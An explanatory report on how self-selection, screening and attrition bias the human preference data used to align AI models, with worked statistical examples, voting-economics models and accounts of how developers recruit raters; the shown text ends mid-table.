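# Self-selection and participation bias in collecting preference data for AI alignment

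## Who takes part when people are asked to judge AI, and who does not

Companies that build AI systems and governments that write policy on them ask people how those systems should behave. The answers, called preference data, include ratings and rankings of AI outputs, votes on proposed rules, and written comments. Developers use much of this data for alignment, which means getting a system to behave in line with human goals and values.

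Most of the people who supply preference data chose to do so, which statisticians call self-selection. It does no harm if the people who stay away want the same things as the people who join. But if participants' preferences differ from those of the target population, the people the organisers want to represent, the resulting error is called participation bias.

### How preferences reach developers and governments

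Comparisons of outputs have the most direct effect on a model. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train the model, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people rank outputs. Second, if several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores any output, including outputs nobody has ranked. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to produce more outputs that score well. A few people's choices can therefore shape a very large number of later conversations.

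Lambert's *Preference Data* reports that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models, though many products also collect judgments from ordinary users by showing two answers side by side or offering thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), only about 40 labelers, mostly English speakers, supplied the human feedback for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many preference judgments still come from a very small pool of annotators, some of them inside the developer's organisation.

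Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue in *Living constitutions* that training on comparisons leaves the values unstated and passes on the biases of the people who made the comparisons. They prefer written rules, which anyone can read and dispute. Anthropic publishes such rules in a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes its own in its Model Spec. McMullan and Frazier (2026) note in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation.

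The public can also vote on the rules. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), 1,002 US adults voted "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The team turned the statements that won agreement across opinion groups into a constitution and trained a model on it. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt, and the company used their rankings and reasons to propose changes to the Model Spec. Snohomish County, Washington, tried something similar for local government's use of AI. There, 40 randomly selected residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI*, an event notice from the US think tank New America.

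Public comment on policy is the most open route, because anyone can write in without being selected for a sample. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a draft policy. Under the draft, AI companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. An agency reads such comments and decides how much weight to give them, without using a reward model or vote count to combine them.

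### Where one person can drop out

Suppose Ruth, a school bus driver in Ohio, firmly believes that chatbots should not give people advice. Her view can be lost at several points before it reaches a preference dataset.

Ruth may never hear of the exercise, largely because of where the organiser chooses to look for people. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a shorter account of the exercise that Huang and colleagues describe, lists the channels the team considered: social media advertisements, newspaper op-eds, its own networks, and groups for people already working in AI. The team instead chose a survey company and a sample that matched US adults on age, gender, income and geography. Each rejected channel would have reached a different public, probably with few bus drivers. If the organiser recruits from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys or paid tasks,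 Ruth hears of the exercise only if she had already chosen to join.

Even if the invitation reaches Ruth, she can decline it, so random invitations do not remove self-selection. The Snohomish assembly took three weekends and more than 1,000 hours of collective work, an average of more than 25 hours for each of its 40 members. Ruth might have to decline a place in an assembly like that because she is not free on Saturdays.

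Organisers may screen out people who have agreed to take part. Anthropic asked candidates what they had discussed with friends or family in the last month and what news they had read in the last four months, and admitted only those who picked generative AI or ChatGPT both times. The team had a decent reason, since participants in unscreened pilots were confused and submitted off-topic text. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure offers little reassurance, because 42% had not, and having heard of a product is a far lower bar than having recently both talked and read about it. "AI should not give advice" was one of the statements that Anthropic left out of the public constitution for lack of agreement, but only people who had passed the screen were asked about it, and nobody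 recorded what the others thought.

OpenAI required its participants to read English, and says outright that this and its other criteria "introduced selection bias".

During the exercise, Ruth can choose to skip a statement openly by pressing "Pass / Unsure". But a missing answer may not be her choice. Participants in the Anthropic exercise cast 34 votes each on average, and 275 statements remained after moderation, so the average participant voted on at most about one in eight of them. Software chose which statements to show each participant. If Ruth has no vote on a statement, she may have seen it and moved on, she may have already stopped voting, or the software may never have shown it to her.

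Finally, she can leave early or fail to come back, which survey researchers call attrition. OpenAI's participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, so some supplied up to four times as many rankings as others. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, brought back 685 of the roughly 1,000 original participants for a later study. Attrition is usually self-selection, but the number who returned doesn't show how many of the others chose to leave. The later study used only 140 prompts and gave returning participants only conversations they had rated before, so some of the original group may have had nothing left to do.

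### Participation bias and other errors

If OpenAI had drawn 1,000 names at random from the target population and everyone had taken part, the result would still have been slightly off by chance. This random sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but participation bias does not if the extra participants resemble the earlier ones. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, received 2.38 million completed questionnaires and predicted that Alf Landon would win the presidency with 57% of the vote. He got less than 38%. Later research attributed most of the error to differences between people who returned the questionnaire and those who did not, although the mailing list also matched the electorate poorly.

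Careless answers are a different problem, because they come from people who did take part. Hitzig and colleagues asked for criteria and deleted entries such as "+1" and "I like this". Lambert expects buyers of preference data to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Attentive people also make skewed judgments. *compar:IA* (2026), on the French government's site for comparing language models, warns that an answer's style, its opening words and how fast it arrives can all sway the rater. Ruth would presumably be open to the same influences, so these distortions would remain even if everyone took part.

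Cleaning the data can reintroduce participation bias. Anthropic removed participants it judged invalid before it built the constitution. Removing people rather than individual entries screens participants after the fact, and it makes the dataset less representative if those people held different views from the rest.

Honest disagreement among participants is not an error, at least when the aim is to learn what a population wants. Beltoft and colleagues propose that when good-faith disagreement about a provision persists after deliberation and correlates with participants' social position, a constitution should mark the provision as contested and print the minority wording beside the main one. RLHF developers have often treated disagreement as an error instead. Coyne points out that when OpenAI chose labelers for InstructGPT, it "soft" rejected people who agreed with its researchers less than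 75% of the time.

Whether that rejection caused participation bias depends on the target population. The InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If so, the target was a group of OpenAI researchers, a labeler who disagreed with them was a poor source of data, and complaints about representativeness are, in Coyne's view, misplaced. Using the same filter in an exercise presented as representing the public would exclude part of the public because of their opinions. Nobody can check for participation bias unless the organiser has said whom the data should represent.

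### Why people stay away

Unlike Ruth, who has a firm view, many people who stay away belong to the indifferent group. They have weak preferences about chatbots or none, and would accept either result. If an organiser presses them, they may well answer, but the answer may not express a real opinion.

Others have a view and would give it if they could. Some are too busy, since ranking four long answers twenty times, with written reasons, is a lot to ask of someone with a second job. The organiser excludes others, such as people who cannot read English. Still others might have had the time and interest to take part but never heard about the request. The FTC, for example, published its draft on 7 July and closed comments on 31 July, so people had 24 days to learn that it wanted comments.

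Some people know about the exercise and care about the subject but refuse to take part because they distrust it. They think the organiser has already decided or wants them there only for show, and they may sometimes be right. Beltoft and colleagues use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, whose lowest level is participation staged to legitimise decisions already made. The FTC's chairman said that comments would help the agency write a final policy that advances the president's goal of American dominance in AI. A critic of that goal could reasonably conclude that a comment would be wasted.

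The effect on a result depends on which of these groups is missing. If indifferent people joined, they would probably weaken a result more than reverse it. Distrustful people could well share a grievance, so a few hundred of them might move a vote a long way in one direction.

Silence alone does not show why people did not take part. On 26 July, with five days to go, the docket for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed 40 comments. By the end of August, the notice's web page had logged 3,058 views. A viewer who left no comment might have agreed with every word, thought the whole process was rigged, or been a lawyer checking the deadline, and the view count does not distinguish between these cases.

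Developers face the same difficulty when they try to learn from clicks. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) stresses that a user who gives no feedback on an answer does not necessarily dislike it. Some answers are also more likely than others to get any feedback, so the answers with feedback are not a representative sample of all answers.

### Three kinds of missing answer

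Statisticians classify missing answers by why they are missing. An answer is missing completely at random when its absence is unrelated to the person or to what the answer would have been. If a server fault deletes one AI rating in ten, regardless of who gave it or what it was, the developer has less data but no new bias. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates skipped ratings this way, by dropping each rating with a fixed probability.

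Answers are missing at random, given known characteristics, when something the organiser has recorded accounts for the gaps. For example, people over 60 may rate fewer chatbot answers than people under 30, so the raw average leans towards the young. If the organiser knows everyone's age, and within each age group the people who rate want the same things as the people who do not, the organiser can correct the average by giving each older rater's answers more weight. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) relies on this condition in a setting where it is easy to defend, because the researchers choose which AI outputs go to human judges, using features they can observe. The condition is harder to defend when people decide for themselves whether to reply, because the organiser does not set the rule they follow.

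Missing answers are troublesome when they are missing not at random, meaning that whether an answer is recorded depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for known characteristics. Suppose a user finds both of a chatbot's answers dreadful and closes the window without choosing. The developer keeps the comparisons in which at least one answer was tolerable and loses the ones that would have been most instructive. In B-Pref, a set of simulated raters that the robotics paper adapts, a rater may skip a pair when both options look poor. B-Pref rightly handles skips separately from mistakes and ties, since a person who likes two answers equally has expressed a preference, unlike one who walks away.

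Researchers encountered this problem in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, well before it arose with chatbots. Users choose which items to rate, and *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) infers that ratings in most real datasets are missing not at random. *Be Causal* (2021) also holds that the assumption that ratings are "missing at random" usually fails, though it uses the term more loosely, for any case in which a rating's absence does not depend on its value.

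The organiser cannot tell which case applies from the recorded answers alone. If 200 women of Ruth's age, income and county took part and another 200 refused, those who refused may think just as the participants do, or they may have refused because of what they think about AI. The recorded answers would be the same either way, so the organiser needs other evidence, such as calls to some of the women who refused.

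## How unequal participation changes a result in theory

Suppose a developer asks all 1,000 adults in a town to vote on a rule that its chatbot should give personal advice when users ask for it. 100 of them strongly oppose the rule, and the other 900 mildly favour it. If 30% of the opponents and 2% of the supporters vote, there will be 30 votes against the rule and 18 for it. The rule loses with 62.5% of the vote against it, even though 90% of the adults favour it.

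Nobody in this example lied or misread the question. The error comes entirely from the gap between the two participation rates.

### Calculating the error

Give each person two numbers: an opinion, which here is 1 for opposing the rule and 0 for favouring it, and a probability of taking part. To find the participants' average opinion, multiply each person's opinion by their probability, average the results over the whole town, and divide by the average probability. The error is the participants' average minus the town's average:

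error = average of (probability × opinion) ÷ average probability − average opinion

Putting both terms over the average probability gives a simpler form:

error = covariance ÷ average probability

where

covariance = average of (probability × opinion) − (average probability × average opinion)

The covariance is positive when people with higher opinion scores are more likely to take part, negative when they are less likely, and zero when the two are unrelated. In Ruth's town, the average of probability times opinion is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 0.030. The average probability is 0.048 and the average opinion is 0.10, so their product is 0.0048. Subtracting this from 0.030 gives a covariance of 0.0252. Dividing the covariance by 0.048 gives an error of 0.525, which is the 52.5 percentage points between 10% and 62.5%.

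Low turnout doesn't bias the expected result by itself. If 2% of both groups voted, the covariance would be zero and the expected result would be 10% against, though with only 20 voters the actual result could differ considerably by chance. Higher turnout doesn't necessarily reduce the bias either. If both rates doubled, to 60% and 4%, 96 people would vote and 62.5% of them would still be opponents.

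The result depends on the ratio between the two groups' voting rates. Supporters outnumber opponents nine to one, so the opponents win if they are more than nine times as likely to vote, and here they are 15 times as likely. A reminder that raised both rates by ten percentage points, to 40% for opponents and 12% for supporters, would reduce the opponents' share of the vote to 27%.

### Why a larger sample may not help

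The formula above is approximate, since 27 opponents might turn up instead of the expected 30. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact version that uses a record of who actually took part, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

The correlation is between taking part and opinion, f is the share of the population that took part, and the standard deviation measures how much opinions in the population differ. In Ruth's town, f is 0.048, so the middle term is 4.45. The standard deviation is 0.3 and the correlation is about 0.39. Multiplying the unrounded values again gives 0.525. The identity holds for any dataset, however it was collected, as long as the recorded answers are true.

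A correlation of 0.39 is very large. Even if all 48 voters had been opponents, it would have reached only 0.67. In a national population, a far smaller correlation can cause a large error, because the middle term grows as the share taking part shrinks. Meng used a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump. If 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, answered a poll with that correlation, the middle term would be 9.95. The standard deviation in a close race is 0.5, so the poll would miss by about 2.5 points, the same as the typical error of a random sample of 400 people.

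AI developers usually hear from far less than 1% of the population. The 1,002 participants in Anthropic's constitution exercise were about one in every 260,000 US adults. On a question that divided the country evenly, a correlation of 0.0002 between participation and opinion would have moved their result by five percentage points. As Meng points out, calculating the correlation requires knowing the true figure from an outside source, such as an election result. No election or official register provides that figure for what the public wants from a chatbot.

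If the developer invites 100 towns exactly like Ruth's, it gets 4,800 votes instead of 48, and 62.5% of them are still against the rule. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 14 points to 1.4, but the result is still 52.5 points off. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), which applies Meng's work to the 2024 US election, shows that if the correlation and the share taking part stay the same, the error measured in standard errors rises with the square root of the sample size. For the towns, it rises from 7.5 standard errors to 75. Phoning one person at random and reporting either 0% or 100% would be more accurate, with a typical error of 30 points.

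Real surveys have gone wrong in a similar way. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | How it found people | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
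| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | A panel recruited by post from address lists | 4.2 points |

In April 2021, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have been. The smallest survey had much wider margins of error, which contained the official figure in 10 of its 11 waves. Its organisers had put more effort into recruitment, for instance by giving tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate about vaccination than one with 2,700.

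The big American surveys had other problems besides self-selection. Delphi–Facebook could not reach people who did not use Facebook, and some respondents may have given false answers. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, argues that Meng's framework leaves out measurement error, and that a survey can get the level wrong and still be useful for following trends. Bradley and colleagues accept that their calculation of the correlation includes measurement error, so "fewer than ten" describes the total damage, not just the part due to self-selection. Their argument about trends is stronger, at least for these surveys, because both big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. They checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure, so being small does not protect a survey from error.

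### Deciding whether to take part

The 30% and 2% in Ruth's town were assumptions. Economists who study voting have a standard way to explain such a gap, which *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout* (Kaplow and Kominers, 2020) presents as a formula. A person takes part if PB − C + D is above zero. P is the chance that their taking part changes the result, and B is how much they gain if their side wins. C is the time and effort it takes, and D is whatever they get from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of having done their duty.

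Say Ruth would give $300 to stop the chatbot from offering advice, and a neighbour would give $20 to let it. Both think a single vote has a 1 in 20 chance of deciding the matter, so voting is worth $15 to Ruth and $1 to the neighbour. If voting takes half an hour that each of them values at $10, and neither enjoys it, Ruth votes and the neighbour doesn't. In a larger group where a minority are like Ruth and the rest are like her neighbour, the minority wins because only its members vote.

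Campbell's *Large Electorates and Decisive Minorities* (1999) is about minorities that decide the result in a large electorate. The PB − C + D rule suggests how this could happen. Suppose people vote only to affect the result, so D is zero, and voting has at least a small cost for everyone. As the electorate grows, P falls, and voting is worthwhile only for people whose stake is many times their cost. Eventually only those with the highest ratio of stake to cost vote, and the side they belong to has the advantage, even if it is a small part of the population. The indifferent majority gains little from its size because almost none of its members vote.

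Many public exercises are closer to meetings than to elections, because participants can make proposals and the result is a compromise. *Meetings with costly participation* (Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner, 2000) models such meetings. Everyone has a favourite policy, faces the same cost of attending, and knows from experience who else is likely to attend. The outcome is a compromise, such as the average or median of the attendees' favourites, and each person attends only if their presence would move it enough to be worth the cost.

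In this model moderates stay at home. If ten attendees' favourite policies average zero on some scale, the average moves to about −1.1 when the attendee at 10 leaves, but only to about −0.1 when the attendee at 1 leaves. Osborne and colleagues also assume, for their main results, that each further step away from a person's favourite policy hurts more than the last. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, leaving hurts the attendee at 10 a hundred times as much as it hurts the attendee at 1.

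Few people attend the meeting, because each person's influence on the average shrinks as more people come. Beyond a certain number of attendees, nobody else finds it worth coming, and that number doesn't depend on the size of the population. If the compromise is the median, the outcome can also be unstable. The attendees are two groups of extremists with no moderates between them, so one person's accidental absence can shift the outcome from one side to the other.

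Osborne and colleagues cite hearings on fishing rules in Rhode Island, where sport fishers wanted conservation and commercial fishers wanted larger catches. One side far outnumbered the other at one hearing, the reverse was true at the next, and the policy reversed accordingly. They acknowledge that this is an anecdote. Two critics found a mistake in their mathematics. In a reply also titled *Meetings with Costly Participation*, Osborne, Rosenthal and Turner (2004) conceded that one attendee's position can be exactly the compromise. In the corrected example, every equilibrium still had a range of moderate positions with no attendees.

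Better evidence comes from the clam fishery off the US mid-Atlantic coast. *Meetings with costly participation* (Turner and Weninger, 2005) found that firms with extreme preferences were much more likely to attend the public meetings that set the rules. An earlier version, a 2001 working paper, reports that participants' opinions did not represent those of everyone subject to the rules. But larger firms, more influential firms and firms closer to the meetings also attended more often, so extreme preferences were only part of the explanation.

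These models suit public comments and open votes much better than paid rating. A paid rater comparing chatbot answers has little idea whether any one choice will change the finished model, and may not care. P is close to zero, so the stake hardly affects the decision to take part. The rater works if the pay is worth the time, so moderates have no particular reason to stay away. Ancient Athens began paying citizens about a day's wage to attend its assembly when absenteeism became a problem. The assumption of equal costs also fails, because reading long English answers for an hour is easy for some people and a chore for others.

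Kaplow and Kominers analyse the case in which only C and D matter. If people's costs and rewards are unrelated to their opinions, participants are representative no matter how few take part. If they are related, participants can have any mixture of opinions, whatever the population thinks. Paying raters therefore removes one cause of participation bias but may introduce another, because a rate of $15 an hour attracts people with spare time and few better-paid options. Whether those people want something different from a chatbot is an empirical question.

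Paying raters more would attract more of them but would not necessarily make the group more representative. Kaplow and Kominers construct an example in which turnout falls steadily while participants increasingly resemble the population, because the burdens and rewards of participating vary more and more for reasons unrelated to opinion.

### Whether strong preferences should count for more

So far 62.5% has been an error because the target was a head count, which gives equal weight to Ruth's $300 stake and her neighbour's $20 stake. If all 100 opponents feel as Ruth does, their stakes total $30,000, against $18,000 for the 900 supporters. The opponents then hold 62.5% of the total stake, which is exactly their share of the vote, because their individual stakes and their participation rate are both 15 times the supporters'. Someone who wants the outcome that does the most total good could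 say that the result was right.

Krishna and Morgan (2012) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*. In their model, the cost of voting varies from person to person and is close to zero for some. People vote only if their stake times their chance of deciding the result exceeds their cost. In a large electorate that chance is tiny, so only people with very low costs vote. At such low costs, somebody with nine times the stake can accept a cost nine times as high, and is therefore about nine times as likely to vote. Krishna and Morgan conclude that a minority of 10% will win if its members care at least nine times as much as the majority. The same side would win as in Ruth's town, but by a narrower margin, because a vote for the side that is behind is more likely to be decisive.

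In Krishna and Morgan's model, compulsory voting gives the wrong result whenever a majority with weak preferences outvotes a minority with more at stake. This is a serious objection to paying indifferent people to take part. On this view, a developer who pays the 900 supporters to vote would let their weak preferences override the minority's stronger ones.

The theorem assumes that costs are unrelated to opinions. Suppose instead that everyone in Ruth's town cares equally, but a local campaign group opposed to AI advice mentions the vote in its newsletter. As a result, 60% of opponents hear about the vote but only 4% of supporters do. Half of those on each side who hear about it take part. The participation rates are again 30% and 2%, and the result is again 62.5% against. The developer would see the same 48 votes as before, even though opponents cared no more than supporters.

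Free time and skill can also affect who participates, and so change the result. A retired lawyer can write a persuasive comment in an evening, while a night-shift nurse with the same stake may never start one. *Information Frictions and Opposed Political Interests* (Heese, 2022) models elections in which voters must make an effort to learn what a policy would do. In one equilibrium, the side that puts more total effort into informing itself wins. A minority with a great deal at stake can win this way, but prior knowledge also matters, because people who already work with AI need less effort to understand a question about chatbots, whatever their stake in the answer.

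Krishna and Morgan also assume that people vote only because they might decide the result. Kaplow and Kominers cite an estimate that a single vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, which can hardly explain why so many people voted. If many people vote out of duty or enjoyment, the few who vote because they might be decisive barely change the total. This objection is weaker for a vote among 48 people, where one vote may well matter. It also doesn't rule out the intensity argument entirely, since Kaplow and Kominers note that a similar result can hold if people who care more get more satisfaction from taking part. That seems likely for people who write angry comments to a regulator.

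Participation is therefore a poor measure of how strongly people feel, because it also depends on their free time, their expertise and whether they happened to hear about the exercise. A developer who wants strong preferences to count for more could ask a random sample how much each person cares. People can easily exaggerate their answers, whereas giving up an evening to take part is harder to fake. But an evening is a much bigger sacrifice for some people than for others, and the developer seldom knows who those people are.

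### What a reward model learns from prolific raters

Developers usually train a reward model by counting each comparison once, rather than each participant once as in a vote, so a person who makes 20 comparisons has 20 times the weight of a person who makes one. *PEBS* (2026) describes the standard method, in which developers pool the comparisons from all the raters and drop the record of who made which.

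Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model (1952), which sets the difference between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Suppose the 48 voters compare pairs in which one answer gives advice and the other politely declines, and everyone chooses according to their view of the rule. If each person makes the same number of comparisons, 62.5% of the choices favor declining, and the reward model scores declining 0.51 higher than advising.

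Now let each opponent make 20 comparisons and each supporter 5, the two ends of the range in OpenAI's public exercise. The opponents supply 600 of the 690 comparisons, or 87%, and declining scores 1.90 higher. If everyone in the town had made the same number of comparisons, advising would have scored 2.20 higher. The whole reversal breaks down into a sum:

−2.20 (opinion in the town) + 2.71 (opponents 15 times as likely to take part) + 1.39 (opponents making four times as many comparisons) = 1.90

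The covariance formula gives the same 87% if the expected number of comparisons per person replaces the probability of taking part. Prolific raters bias the result only if their opinions differ from everyone else's, as they might if people who hold one view care more about the subject or need the money more.

Training the language model can worsen the imbalance. The reward model gives declining a higher score for every user, so if the developer trains hard enough for high scores, the chatbot will decline almost every time. The supporters made 13% of the comparisons, but their preferred answer might appear in far fewer than 13% of conversations.

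Real raters are less consistent than the ones in this example, which creates another problem. *PEBS* points out that pooled fitting produces a score for an "average rater" who matches no actual person. That score can also favour a different answer than the average of the raters' individual scores. Suppose one rater in ten strongly prefers declining and chooses it 99% of the time, while the other nine slightly prefer advice and choose it 60% of the time. If each person's scores were fitted separately and then averaged, the result would slightly favour declining. When their choices are pooled, 54% are for advice, so the reward model favours advising. A single comparison can record only which answer a person preferred, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one. The intensity argument is therefore weaker here than in a vote with voluntary turnout, unless people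 who care more also supply more comparisons.

More comparisons of the same kind do not remove this distortion. In tests reported in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the error of models fitted only to choices levelled off because raters' tastes differed. The paper's method also uses how long each rater took to choose, and recovers the average preference of the population the raters come from. It does this without identifying them, which is useful because large datasets are often anonymous or contain only a few comparisons from each person. But if that population is people who agreed to rate chatbots, the average describes only them.

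Developers may not notice that their results depend on who did the rating. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined 10,461 comparisons of answers from six models, each judged twice by crowdworkers and twice by screened experts. The two groups often disagreed about which answer was better, yet their majority choices ranked the six models in the same order. The disagreements could still affect a reward model, because it learns from individual comparisons and not from the final ranking. The rankings also matched largely because there were so few models. With ten models, the same kind of disturbance changed the ranking 86% of the time. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on another dataset, but it had only one person per conversation, so they could not tell whether someone else would have chosen differently.

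A developer who records who made each comparison can at least give every rater the same total weight. In Ruth's town, this would remove the 1.39 that came from opponents making more comparisons, but the 2.71 would remain because the other 952 people made no comparisons.

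## Surveys comparing paid raters with the wider population

Paid raters could resemble the public more closely than the 48 people who voted in Ruth's town, because pay gives people with weak preferences a reason to take part. But paid raters also chose to join a platform and accept the task, and the developer kept only those who passed whatever tests it set and did the work well enough.

### How someone becomes a paid rater

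Crowdworkers do paid online jobs through platforms such as Prolific, whose members answer surveys and rate AI outputs; Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small jobs; and Upwork, where companies hire freelancers. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, cites evidence that crowdworkers are younger and better educated than the general population, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and more time alone.

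Once she has joined, Ruth can take only the tasks whose filters she passes. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) admitted only Prolific members who lived in the US or UK, spoke English as their first language, had attended some college, and had an approval rating of 95% or more. An approval rating is the share of a worker's past submissions that clients accepted. If clients had rejected one of Ruth's ten submissions, her rating would be 90% and she could not take part.

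Prospective raters may have to pass a test. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) gave Prolific members with degrees a trial task in labelling how parts of a text relate to each other, and offered further work only to those who got at least half of it right. This makes sense when a task has right answers, but if the task is to say which of two chatbot answers is better, the developer has little to mark candidates against except its own staff's opinions.

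OpenAI used its staff's opinions to choose the contractors for InstructGPT, hiring about 40 through Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists four selection criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers checked how often each candidate agreed with them, with a soft cutoff of 75% for both tasks. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, which the researchers marked out of seven, and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech. A candidate who thinks chatbots should not give advice would rank every polite refusal at the top, and would probably fail if the researchers preferred the helpful answers.

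Anthropic screened workers less strictly than OpenAI. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers invited US MTurk workers who held Amazon's "Master" qualification. They reviewed only the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages to the model. They guessed that people who write well also judge well. They deliberately did not select workers for agreement with researchers, which they later measured at only about 63%. The average Anthropic crowdworker would have missed OpenAI's agreement cutoff, although the two companies measured agreement on different tasks.

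Anthropic's method avoids removing people for their opinions, but it favours fluent writers with time to spare. The company also restricted recruitment to Americans with a good record on MTurk, because it had tried the platform's general and international workers and judged the quality considerably lower. It based that judgement on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

Screening continues after hiring. In a project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, OpenAI kept good labelers for as long as the project ran and fired the worst performers, judging quality partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Yet leaving out data from workers who agreed less often did not improve the reward model. This is only one project, but it suggests that a developer can tolerate more disagreement than its hiring tests allow.

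Workers know that their income depends on approval. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied people who tagged misogynistic tweets and found that approval ratings, expected earnings and the fear of rejection led them to put the instructions ahead of their own values. A rater like Ruth might therefore pass the tests and stay for months by choosing the answers she thinks the developer wants, and the dataset would then not include her own opinions.

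Selection can leave a very small group of raters. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, 56 contractors passed a paid trial of a few hours, and five of them supplied about half the data.

### What developers and researchers disclose

Most of these details come from papers published in 2021 and 2022. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) read the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, the latest from August 2025. He found that the early papers described recruitment in some detail, while the later ones gave little or no detail.

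OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and its successors add no information about how the company hires or selects raters. Google mentions considering diversity for some of its data collection, but doesn't say whether that includes preference data. Meta described reading, writing and guideline tests for the people who worked on Llama 2, but gave no headcount or demographics. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen include none of these details. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 state that outside platforms are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers". If the platforms do the recruiting, Anthropic may not know who turned the work down.

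Chalkidis suspects commercial secrecy, but he also points out that developers now train largely on model-generated data. Human raters may matter less to these companies than they did in 2022. This remains unclear because OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their most recent documents how they use human ratings, if they use them at all.

Even the early disclosures are incomplete. OpenAI's demographic figures for its InstructGPT labelers come from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 people answered, fewer than half of the group. Three quarters of the 19 were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. Chalkidis repeats such percentages as if they described all the labelers, but the 19 chose to respond, and nobody knows whether the other 20 or so were similar.

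Academic researchers disclose more, but seldom what a reader would need to judge participation bias. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for people who build datasets, warns that annotators from different communities can label the same material very differently. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined what 1,603 natural language processing (NLP) papers from 2018 to 2025 reported. Those papers contained 2,667 annotation tasks.

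| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reports it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers that used people to evaluate a model's outputs, the work closest to preference rating, reported less than papers that used people to build a dataset. Reporting had been improving before 2022, when the field's main conferences introduced a checklist that covers annotation, and it improved more slowly afterwards.

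The 90.4% is less reassuring than it looks, because the 21 details that Kunilovskaya and colleagues looked for in each paper don't include how many people the researchers invited, how many declined or how many dropped out. A paper can get full marks for recruitment just by naming its recruitment method. The true rates may also be lower, because the team searched for papers with terms such as "human evaluation" in the title or abstract, and researchers who use those terms there may be more careful than most. A language model extracted the details and matched a set of agreed human labels about 80% of the time, roughly as often as two human readers matched each other. The percentages are therefore reasonable estimates, but individual entries could be wrong.

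### The same questions on two panels

To find out whether raters want different things from everyone else, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions. In November and December 2024 the Sentience Institute, a US research organisation, gave one survey to 1,510 American adults on Prolific and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos, a market research company. The survey asked whether AI systems have minds, how people should treat them if they are sentient (able to feel), and how much of a threat they pose.

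The institute paid for Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which fills quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. The Ipsos sample matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
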